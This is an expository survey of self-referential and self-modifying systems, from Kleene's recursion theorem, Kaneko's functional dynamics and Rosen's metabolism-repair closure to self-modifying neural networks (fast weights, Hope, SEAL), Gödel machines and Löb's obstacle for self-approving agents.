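The third rule corresponds to the infinite sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + .... Kauffman, in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, shows that the answer −1 comes from ignoring a term that grows without limit. The furnace loop likewise has a fixed point at zero error whether it multiplies errors by 0.7 or by 1.7, but it returns to that point only when the factor is 0.7. "Halve and add one" converges because each step halves the gap between any two numbers.

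None of these four rules ever changes. Rocha argues that, in general, a system with a constant structure cannot escape its own set of stable states. It has to change that structure to classify its surroundings in a new way, and Rocha thinks useful changes have so far always depended on an outside influence, such as a training procedure or natural selection. A rule can change itself only if it operates on itself.

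### A program that knows its own text

Suppose a furnace program has to print a copy of itself with the sign of its gain reversed. On most computers, it could read its own source file. Without that file, the task looks impossible, because the program would have to include its own text, which would include another copy, and so on.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that a program can always obtain its own text. This is the recursion theorem. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a short proof, which depends on using one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as data. The same device works in English:

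Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints exactly the instruction.

For programs, let T be any task that uses a program's text, r, and some further input, w. The first part of the construction is a program that writes other programs:

```
BUILD
  Input: the text of a program M
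  Print this program:
      Input: w
      Run M on the text of M, and call the output r
      Do task T with r and w
```

The second part is the program that BUILD prints when M is BUILD itself:

```
SELF
  Input: w
  Run BUILD on the text of BUILD, and call the output r
  Do task T with r and w
```

When SELF runs, r is the output of BUILD when given its own text, which is the text of SELF. There is no infinite regress because SELF stores only the text of BUILD and computes its own text from it.

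If T is "print r", SELF prints itself. If T is "print r with the sign of the gain reversed", SELF prints the modified furnace program. The theorem therefore gives a self-modifying program complete information about its own rule, far more than the homeostat or a self-tuning regulator had, but no way of telling which changes would help. Gödel machines, which rewrite themselves only after proving that a change is useful, need this kind of information about their own rules.

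Hartley Rogers later restated the theorem in terms of fixed points. For any computable procedure that turns programs into other programs, at least one program behaves the same before and after the change. This need not severely limit self-modification, because the program whose behavior stays the same can be useless. For example, if the procedure makes every program add 1 to its output, the only programs that behave the same afterward are those that never output a number, such as one that runs forever.

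Having its own text also does not let a program predict everything it will do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program would accept a given input. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

Fenner uses a similar argument to show that no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If one could, it could be used to generate an endless list of programs that cannot be shortened. A program with access to its own text could search this list for an entry longer than itself and then imitate it. The program would then be a shorter equivalent of that entry, which is a contradiction. A self-modifying program can still shorten its code, but it has no general method for finding the shortest version.

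### A function mixed with itself

SELF reads its own text but leaves it unchanged. Kataoka and Kaneko, in *Functional Dynamics I* (2000), study a function that changes by being applied to itself. They had in mind biology and language, where rules are made of the same material as the things that follow them. A gene is a chemical that acts as a rule for other chemicals, and a dictionary explains words with other words.

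At each step, they replace the function with a mixture of itself and its composition with itself:

fₙ₊₁(x) = (1 − ε)·fₙ(x) + ε·fₙ(fₙ(x))

The number ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the composition goes into the mixture. With ε = 1, the composition replaces the function. Suppose the function sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to itself. The new function applies the old one twice, so it sends all three elements to 3.

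| Element | Goes to, at first | Goes to, after one step | Goes to, after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Kataoka and Kaneko call 3 a type-I fixed point, because the function sends it to itself. Elements 1 and 2 become type-II fixed points, because the function sends them to a type-I point. Not every function settles. If the function sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, the ring reverses direction at every step. A ring of four splits into two pairs and then into four separate points, but a ring with an odd number of elements never splits.

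With ε = 1, each step only doubles the number of times the original function has been applied, so the results contain nothing that ordinary repetition would not produce. Mixing makes a real difference. Let the starting function be "halve and add one" and let ε be 0.5:

f₀(x) = 0.5x + 1

f₁(x) = 0.375x + 1.25

f₂(x) = 0.258x + 1.484

The slope shrinks towards zero, and the rule itself approaches a constant function that returns 2 for every input, just as repeating "halve and add one" made every starting number approach 2.

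*Function Dynamics* (Takahashi, Kataoka and colleagues, 2001) proves that the settled part of the function can never shrink. If f(x) = x, then the new value at x is (1 − ε)x + εx, which is x again. A type-II point also keeps its value, by a similar calculation. If the starting function is continuous and never decreases, it turns into a staircase, with a single value across each step. Kataoka and Kaneko call this articulation and compare it to how a language divides a continuous range into separate words.

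A function with a hump can behave in more complicated ways. In simulations that started from f₀(x) = 3.9x(1 − x), the function settled into a few flat steps when ε was 0.60. At 0.80, some regions between the flat steps kept folding into finer and finer detail, and at 0.96 no flat steps remained.

The settled points can also act as a rule for points that have not settled. An example with ε = 0.5 needs only five points.

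| Step | f(0) | f(1/3) | f(1/2) | f(2/3) | f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The value at 1/2 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. When it is 1/3, its next value is 2/3, which is halfway between 1/3 and f(1/3). When it is 2/3, its next value is 1/3, which is halfway between 2/3 and f(2/3). The other four entries stay constant and determine how the middle one moves, so they work as a rule while the middle entry works as a state. These roles depend on which entries happen to have settled and were not assigned by anyone.

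In *Functional Dynamics II*, Kataoka and Kaneko find that such cycles also appear when the starting function is random. They also build functions in which one moving part drives another, so that the second follows a changing rule, and they show that a chain of such levels can continue indefinitely. Takahashi and colleagues add an example in which two parts take turns driving each other. These higher levels are less impressive than the simple cycles, because the researchers carefully chose the starting functions to produce them.

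The mixing formula and the value of ε never change, so here too, a larger rule stays the same while the parts under it change. The system also has no plant to control and nothing that favours one function over another. It shows that a division between rule and state can develop without a designer, but not that the resulting rule will be useful. Kataoka and Kaneko call the model abstract and metaphorical as an account of language.

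### Rosen's metabolism and repair

The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen thought that living things differ from machines because they produce their own rules. Enzymes turn nutrients into the substances a cell needs, but they wear out, and the cell has to make new ones. Rosen represented this with three equations, which Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write as follows:

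f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

B(f) = Φ

A stands for the nutrients, f for the metabolism, including its enzymes, and B for the resulting network of products. Φ (phi) is the repair function, which makes f out of B. Something also has to make Φ, and if that were a new function, something would have to make it too. Rosen avoided this endless series by having B, which the system already produces, make Φ, so only A comes from outside. He called this closure to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about.

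*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a small chemical version. Two ingredients, S and T, combine into ST with the help of a catalyst, STU. The system makes this catalyst itself, using a third outside ingredient, U. It has to keep making it because catalysts break down and growth dilutes them.

The third equation is the hardest to defend as biology. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that it does not follow from the rest of Rosen's scheme and would be better as a postulate. Mossio and colleagues think it implausible that B would use f as raw material. Cells use enzymes to make nucleic acids, but not as raw material.

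### Can a computer simulate the closed loop?

Rosen claimed in *Life Itself* (1991) that no Turing machine could simulate a system with this closure. Kampis's claim about chemistry was similar, but Rosen offered a proof. In outline, it has three steps:

1. To simulate a function, a Turing machine must stop after finitely many steps with the right output.
2. The parts of a machine are separable, so a component that appears in two roles counts as two components.
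3. The f that makes B and the f that Φ makes are then different components. Each needs its own maker, those makers need makers, and the series never ends.

Mossio and colleagues reply with lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which everything is a function and any function can take any other function as input, including itself. Substituting the first and third of Rosen's equations into the second leaves a single condition on f:

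f = f(A)(f)(f(A))

On the right, f acts on A, the result acts on f, and that result acts on f(A). If G(x) stands for x(A)(x)(x(A)), the condition is f = G(f), so f has to be a fixed point of G. To construct one, let W(x) = G(x(x)). Applying W to itself gives

W(W) = G(W(W))

so W(W) is a suitable f. This is the same device as running BUILD on its own text. It also gives Kauffman a way to construct eigenforms without an infinite expression.

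This solution has a serious weakness. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that its computation never halts, so Rosen's proof might be correct under his own strict definition of simulation. They answer that the theory of computation needs programs that run forever. But this program never outputs a B or anything else, because a computer can't work out what f does without first working out what f does.

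The recursion theorem provides a better answer. Fenner proves a version for two programs that each have the text of both, and the same method works for three. One can therefore write three programs that satisfy Rosen's equations:

| Program | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f | A | the text of B |
| B | the text of f | the text of Φ |
| Φ | the text of B | the text of f |

Each program halts after printing the next one, and as long as someone supplies A, the cycle can repeat. Mossio and colleagues also suggest that the best way to build a simulation is with three programs that write one another. Such programs seem enough to refute the claim that no computer can simulate a solution to the three equations. They also show how little the equations require, because the programs can ignore the content of their inputs and metabolise nothing.

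*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen, arguing that closure is all or nothing and that adding mechanical parts can never produce it, just as a chain of ever shorter straight lines never becomes a true curve. The second claim does not follow from the first. If Φ printed an unrelated fourth program, the loop would be open, but editing Φ to print f would close it in one step.

A stronger defence uses Rosen's distinction between a simulation and a model. A model, unlike a simulation, has to reproduce the causes in the original system. A cell makes the enzymes that do its work, whereas the three programs make one another's text but not the processor that runs them. Mossio and colleagues agree that, in this sense, no computer program can be a true model of closure. This limits what programs can build, but it does not prevent a computer from calculating what a closed system will do. A factory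 that made all its own machinery, including its computers, might well have the kind of closure that Rosen meant.

The regress in Rosen's argument also depends on leaving out time. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the argument treats living systems as unchanging in time and independent of their material. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, argue more generally that time turns a paradox of self-reference into a process. If today's enzymes make tomorrow's products, and those products help make the next day's enzymes, nothing has to exist before itself. The cycle needs only a first set of enzymes, which a new cell gets from its parent.

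## Neural networks that rewrite their own weights while running

A neural network's weights are its rule. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of input numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, and passes the result on. Training finds the weights by gradient descent, which, like the MIT rule, moves each weight against the slope of the error. After training, the weights normally stay constant. A chatbot can use something a person wrote ten minutes ago because the conversation is part of its input, but its weights stay the same. Even AI agents that edit their own code usually don't change the underlying model's weights.

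A network that changes its own weights has to specify the changes using far fewer numbers than it has weights. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but produces only 1,000 numbers at a time.

### Fast weights

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way around this that uses two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network's weights stay constant after training. For each input, it produces two lists of numbers. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a table of changes to the fast network's weights, so two lists of 1,000 numbers specify a million changes.

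The fast network works as a memory. One list, the key, determines where to write, and the other, the value, determines what to write. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 version called DeltaNet, whose slow network also produces a query, which determines what to read, and a learning rate. DeltaNet writes with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 and which moves a stored value a fraction of the way to its target. If the stored value is 0, the target is 3 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value becomes 1.5 after one write and 2.25 after two. Adding half the target each time would instead give 1.5, 3, 4.5 and so on without end.

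For a whole matrix, the delta rule is

W(t+1) = W(t) + β·(v − W(t)·k)·kᵀ

where k is the key, v is the value, β is the learning rate and kᵀ is the key written as a row. W(t)·k is what the memory currently returns for that key.

Writing a value under one key also changes what the memory returns for overlapping keys. Suppose the memory has two weights, (2.25, 0), so that it returns 2.25 for the key (1, 0). The network now writes the value 0 under the key (0.5, 0.5), again with a rate of 0.5. The memory previously returned 1.125 for this key, so both weights fall by 0.28, and the key (1, 0) now returns 1.97. This is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network learned earlier.

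The slow network is the update rule here, and it never changes. In 2021 Irie and colleagues added another network to program the slow one, but they point out that the highest network in such a hierarchy always has constant weights.

### A matrix that programs itself

In papers from 1992 and 1993, Schmidhuber had suggested a way to collapse the hierarchy. His network had special inputs and outputs for reading and changing any of its own weights, including those that controlled the changes. Each weight had a binary address, so a network with a million weights would need 20-bit addresses.

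Irie and colleagues replaced the addresses with keys and values. A single matrix produces the layer's output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β, and then uses the last three to change itself:

y, k, q, β = W·φ(x)

v̄ = W·φ(k)

v = W·φ(q)

W′ = W + σ(β)·(v − v̄)·φ(k)ᵀ

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and φ usually makes the entries of a list positive and scales them to add up to 1. The update makes the matrix respond to the key a little more as it already responds to the query. No target comes from outside. Substituting v and v̄ into the last line gives

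W′ = W·[I + σ(β)·(φ(q) − φ(k))·φ(k)ᵀ]

so the new matrix is the old one multiplied by a matrix that the old one produced.

This kind of feedback can easily make the weights grow without limit. Suppose the input is always 1, φ is omitted, and W consists of four numbers, which are the values of y, k, q and β. If β is 0, the learning rate is σ(0) = 0.5, and each update multiplies all four numbers by 1 + 0.5·(q − k)·k. The table starts with y = 2 in both cases.

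| Step | y, starting with k = 1 and q = 0.5 | y, starting with k = 0.5 and q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 6.37 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 109 |

In the right-hand column, the key and query grow with the output, so each update is larger than the last. The function φ prevents this by holding keys and queries to a constant total size, and Irie and colleagues call it crucial for stability.

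The four equations themselves never change, and neither do the layers around the matrix. Training also sets the matrix's initial weights. It runs the network through many sequences, with all the self-made updates, and adjusts the initial weights so that those updates lead to fewer errors. The initial weights therefore have to contain both a first guess at the task and a method of learning. They also limit what can follow. In the equations above, every column of W′ is a mixture of the columns of W, so no series of updates can add an ingredient that the initial matrix lacked. (The working version has four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix, and the limit then applies to each part separately.)

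### What self-reference adds

The first test was few-shot classification. The network receives a few labelled images from each of five classes that did not occur in training, and then has to classify another image. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The images came from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a set of colour photographs.

| Method | Omniglot, 1 example per class | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples |
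|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix | 97.4% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| DeltaNet | 97.2% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| SNAIL, a general sequence network | 99.1% | 45.1% | 55.2% |
| MAML, which trains initial weights for later gradient descent | 98.7% | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| HyperTransformer, built for few-shot tasks | 96.2% | 53.8% | 67.1% |

The self-referential matrix learned to make useful changes to itself, but did no better overall than DeltaNet, whose slow weights stay constant. That is not very surprising, since one good update rule should be enough for one kind of task.

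A change of task gives a network more opportunity to change its update rule. In the next experiment, the network classified Omniglot characters, receiving each correct label one step late. After 74 steps, the images switched without warning to Mini-ImageNet photographs. The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet were almost equally accurate on the characters, at 92.3% and 92.2%, but on the photographs the self-referential matrix scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%.

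The last experiment trained one network on six video games at once and tested it on levels it had not seen. The self-referential matrix averaged a normalised score of 20.0, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. When Irie and colleagues kept the self-modification but erased its effects every 50 steps, the score was only 16.1, so changing weights during a game clearly helped. It is much less certain that changing the update rule also helped, because the scores of both the self-referential matrix and DeltaNet varied by nearly 2 points between runs and sets of levels. The self-referential matrix was also slower, at 1,700 game steps per second compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for a network with constant weights.

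Irie and colleagues also warn that, over longer runs, the matrix's changes are not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained for.

*Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2018) describes a type of neural network whose weight matrix is the output of one of its own neurons. This is possible because the neurons pass on vectors and other structured data instead of single numbers. The matrix has room for infinitely many neurons, but only finitely many of its entries are non-zero at any time, and a neuron is active only if it has a non-zero connection. Making a zero entry non-zero therefore adds a part to the network, much as Pask said that creating an element is equivalent to activating one from a large stock. Bukatin and Anthony present this mainly as a way of writing programs, and leave open whether it can compete with ordinary programming languages.

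### Training on the text being read

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most are Transformers, whose attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. This gives nearly perfect recall, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. Test-time training avoids that growth by storing the text in the weights. The model can keep training while it reads because the text contains the right answers to its predictions.

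Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built such a model. Its attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one step of gradient descent:

W(i+1) = W(i) − η·(average slope of the prediction error over those 1,000 tokens)

where η is the learning rate. Updating after every token would make the process slow and unstable, because a single unusual token could produce an enormous step. Only some of the weights change. They belong to the MLP layers, the ordinary layers between the attention layers, in the last quarter of the network. Changing the attention layers as well made training unstable. Each block that changes also has an extra MLP layer with constant weights, to protect what the model learned before.

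As with the self-referential matrix, the initial weights have to suit the later updates. Tandon and colleagues compared two ways of finding them, using a small network without attention. Ordinary training produced initial weights that worked well without updates, and updating them while reading helped only slightly. When they instead trained the initial weights to give low error after the updates, the network did almost as well as one with full attention. This training requires second derivatives because it differentiates through every update step.

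A model with 3 billion weights had lower prediction error on texts of 128,000 tokens than one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast. Part of the gain doesn't depend on long texts. In a smaller model reading 8,000 tokens, where both versions had full attention, the updates reduced the average error from 2.827 to 2.805, which corresponds to giving the correct next token about 2% more probability.

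This makes the model worse at recalling details. In one test, it had to find a pass-key hidden in a long text. It always succeeded at 8,000 tokens, where attention still covered the whole text, but only 6% of the time at 128,000, compared with 99% for full attention. The weights keep what helps to predict the text in general, and an arbitrary number that occurs once helps very little.

More storage improves the result up to a point. In a 24-layer network, updating only the last one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts. Updating six was enough, and twelve did about as well. Updating more layers also takes more computation. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which uses the same kind of signal, avoids sending full gradients through every adapted layer because this would take a lot of computation and prevent the model from processing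 pieces of text in parallel.

Tandon and colleagues also describe their model as a recurrent network whose state is its changing weights. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues point out that the weight changes made in test-time training disappear once the text that caused them is gone.

### Memories that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues designed a model called Hope to keep some of what it learns. It has two parts. The first resembles the self-referential matrix. It uses separate small networks, called memories, to produce the key, the value, the learning rate and the retention, which is the fraction of the old memory that is kept at each step. Another memory stores the content. Each memory generates the target for its own update, and all of them change as the model reads. The projection that produces the query stays constant.

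The second part is a chain of MLP layers that update at different intervals. When new text overwrites knowledge in a fast layer, a slower layer may still contain it, and training connects the layers so that the knowledge can return to the fast one.

With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense and reading tests. Titans, an earlier Google model whose memory also changes while it runs, averaged 56.8%, and a standard Transformer averaged 53.4%. In experiments that changed one part of Hope at a time, accuracy fell most, by 3 points, when the network that produces the values stayed constant after training. Removing the chain of slower layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. These experiments are better evidence for self-modification than the overall scores because the compared models differ in only one respect.

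Hope also solved every task in a set of formal-language tests, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A Transformer scored 46% at best on these tests. The self-referential matrix solved every task too, as did the LSTM, an older recurrent network with constant weights, so the tasks do not require self-modification. Hope's advantage is that its training can run in parallel, because it computes the updates for a whole chunk of text from the memories as they were at the start of the chunk.

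Exact recall is again the weak point. When a model had to find the right one of several marked items hidden in 16,000 tokens, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and a Transformer 61.4%.

To measure forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked for translations into English. An ordinary language model could learn either language from its prompt, but did far worse after receiving both in sequence. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory lost much less, and nearly matched the ordinary model's results on one language at a time. This version used ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying part, so the result supports updating memory at several speeds but is little evidence about self-modification.

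*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that Hope's method is still not enough for lasting learning. The method mainly strengthens memories that the model keeps retrieving, and its updates depend only on the current context, so they miss connections between new and old knowledge. The paper compares this to how people strengthen memories while awake, rather than to how they reorganise them during sleep.

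### A limit on the step size

The runaway in the four-number example also occurs in full-sized networks. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted Hope's self-modifying part to images, using five memories that change as the network scans an image. At each step, all five are multiplied by the same matrix:

T = α·I − η·(2k − v)·kᵀ

Here α is the retention, η is the learning rate, and k and v are the key and value. The memories can grow whenever the product of η, the length of k and the length of 2k − v exceeds 1 + α. Larger memories then produce larger values and learning rates, so the growth can compound.

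Their remedy limits the learning rate to

η_max = (1 − α)/(length of k − v)

The network produces a rate η but uses η_max·(1 − exp(−η/η_max)), which is close to η when η is small and stays below the limit η_max. If the retention is 0.9 and k − v has length 0.5, η_max is 0.2, so a rate of 0.02 becomes 0.019 and a rate of 1 becomes 0.199. Peng and colleagues prove that this limit and a second one, on the retained part of the memory, prevent the memories from growing in overall size.

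Under the proof's conditions, a memory that retains 99% of its content per step leaves only 1% for the part of the update that could cause growth, so a network cannot combine long retention with fast self-modification. Projection in adaptive control also gives up some freedom for safety, but it limits the settings themselves rather than how fast they change.

Without the cap on the learning rate, the network's values diverged early in training. Removing the other limit made no difference to accuracy. The complete network classified 82.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 81.7% when only the content memory changed while the network processed an image and the rules for changing it stayed constant. As in the experiments by Irie and colleagues, changing the update rule adds a little, but most of the network's ability seems to come from other sources.

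### Models that write their own training data

Hope and VisionHOPE compute their weight changes from short formulas. A language model can also write text and then train on it, which lets it use everything it has learned to determine what a change should contain. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called SEAL. When the model receives a passage, it writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on this list then changes the weights, and the change remains when the passage is no longer in the input.

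SEAL learns to write better self-edits as follows:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. For each self-edit, a copy of the model trains on it.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to produce the self-edit that led to the best answers for each passage.
5. The process repeats once with new passages.

The signal is therefore the changed model's performance, which is much closer to the final goal than the prediction error used in test-time training. Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a 7-billion-weight model, using one passage at a time and 200 passages together.

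| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so rewriting the passage matters a great deal. On single passages, SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by 0.7 points across 974 questions, which is too small a gap to mean much. Its 7-point improvement over the same model's untrained self-edits is far more convincing.

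In a second experiment, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. SEAL's choices led to a correct solution in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose and 100% for settings chosen by people. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, with five attempts at each, and had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The result shows that a model can learn to choose its own training settings, but not how well this would work on puzzles in general.

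SEAL's self-edits supply only data and settings, while the fine-tuning procedure and the template for writing self-edits stay the same. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) observes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Each test of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and questioning a separate copy of the model. One round has 750 tests, three for each self-edit, and takes about six hours on two H100 processors.

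Forgetting is a more basic problem, because SEAL's changes are meant to last. Zweiger and colleagues applied eight self-edits in a row, each for a new passage, and found that answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, though the model did not collapse. SEAL's reward does not penalise self-edits that damage older knowledge. The researchers suggest adding such a penalty during training, which would require still more questions for every test.

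The reward also requires questions with known answers for every passage, and most text has none. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. If the model misinterpreted the passage, though, the same mistake could appear in both the self-edit and the test, and the reward would then reinforce it.

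## Programs that rewrite their own code

SEAL changes a model's weights, but the code that makes the changes stays the same. A program that edits its own source code can also change how it makes changes. It can also break itself, so it needs a way to decide which edits to keep. One approach is to accept an edit only after proving from axioms that it will help. Another is to run the edited program and measure how well it performs.

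### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. A rewrite is useful if it raises the expected value of a utility function, such as the total reward the machine will collect over the rest of its lifetime.

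The designer supplies the axioms for the proofs. They describe what each hardware instruction does, what the machine may assume about its environment, how rewards arise and what u is. They also describe p itself, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The search then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs a small program called a proof technique, which builds a proof one line at a time. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, or report the present contents of some part of the machine's memory.
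2. The proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, called switchprog.
3. A checking routine tests whether the latest line is a target theorem, meaning a statement that running switchprog is better than carrying on.
4. If it is, and there is enough time left, the routine hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

A target theorem compares two futures that differ in a single bit:

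u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over at t₁. If it is 0, p carries on and keeps searching.

The furnace with the swapped wires is a short example. Suppose the axioms state that the error grows by a fifth per step without control, and that b is either 1 or −1. With a gain of 0.5, the machine measures an error of 10 and then 17. It can now prove that b is −1, that its present gain will multiply each error by 1.7, and that the opposite gain would multiply it by 0.7. If large errors lower the utility, it can reach a target theorem for reversing the gain in only a few more lines of proof.

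But if a draught that the axioms omit also cools the furnace by 3 degrees per step, the error goes from 10 to 14, while the axioms allow only 7 or 17. The machine's memory now contradicts its axioms, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. The searcher could therefore prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including one that wrecks the furnace. A designer can avoid this by writing axioms about the environment that give every outcome a nonzero probability.

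### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine can therefore accept the first rewrite that helps, even though a better one could turn up later. The proof is short, because the option to keep searching already includes everything the searcher would find later.

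Suppose a machine has a million steps to live and earns one unit of reward every 100 steps. It finds a rewrite that earns one unit every 50 steps but deletes the proof searcher. Switching now would earn 20,000 units. If the searcher would otherwise find a program earning one unit every 10 steps, the right decision depends on when:

| When the searcher would find the better program | Reward from waiting | Reward from switching now |
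|---|---|---|
| After 200,000 steps | 82,000 | 20,000 |
| After 900,000 steps | 19,000 | 20,000 |

"Globally optimal" therefore means better than what this searcher would achieve by continuing to search. If the searcher is slow, a mediocre rewrite counts as optimal because the searcher wouldn't find a better one in time.

Proving what a searcher will find in the next 900,000 steps also looks very hard, but Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes.

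The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to the probability P(w) that the designer assigns to each technique w. In phase i, every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. If technique w would find a proof in f steps, the search takes at most a constant multiple of f steps. This multiple is roughly 1/P(w), which does not depend on the size of the problem but can be enormous. For example, a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of ten, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. It first runs in a phase with a budget of about 10²⁰ steps, which would take a computer about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second.

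In principle, the machine can remove such delays by rewriting its own searcher, but it has to find that first rewrite with the original searcher. Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and argues that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong as a general claim. Engineers improved autopilots and ore crushers for decades by trying changes and measuring the results, usually without a proof that a change would help.

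### Löb's obstacle

A machine that relies on proofs has a deeper problem when its new version will also rely on them. Suppose version 1 of a furnace controller acts only when it can prove that its action will keep the error below 100 degrees. It must decide whether to install version 2, which follows the same policy with the same logic but searches for proofs faster. Version 1 can't check all of version 2's future actions in advance, since that would defeat the purpose of the upgrade. It needs a general argument that version 2 will act only on what it has proved, and that what it has proved is true.

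*Löb's theorem* creates a problem for the second half of this argument. The theorem applies to any logic at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if such a logic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. The logic can therefore prove that its own proof of X would guarantee X only when it can already prove X.

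The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as the recursion theorem. Let T be the logic, and assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X".

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X".
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Putting the two together, T proves X.
3. T can carry out the reasoning of step 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
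4. With the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then X". That is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. By step 2, T proves X.

If X is "0 = 1", the theorem means that T cannot prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent. For the controller, X is "this action keeps the error below 100 degrees". Version 1 can accept version 2's proof of X only if version 1 can prove X itself.

Version 1 could still approve a successor with a weaker logic. Let A₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let A₁ be A₀ plus the axiom "whatever A₀ proves is true", and so on up to A₅. A machine that uses A₅ can approve a successor that uses A₄. After five such rewrites, the machine uses A₀ and can't approve another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a similar chain, in which each agent must prove that its successor's logic is consistent, because any action can be justified in an inconsistent logic.

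The Gödel machine can't prove in general that its own proofs of usefulness are true. This obstacle also seems to affect Schmidhuber's example of the faster subroutine, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the related point that a self-modifying machine cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. The Gödel machine may still find some useful rewrites, such as replacing part of its problem solver with a faster equivalent, but rewrites whose value depends on future proofs are much harder to justify.

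### Agents that approve copies of themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They called agents "tiling" if they will approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Workshops with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano refined the results, according to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Nobody has removed the obstacle completely, but several partial workarounds exist.

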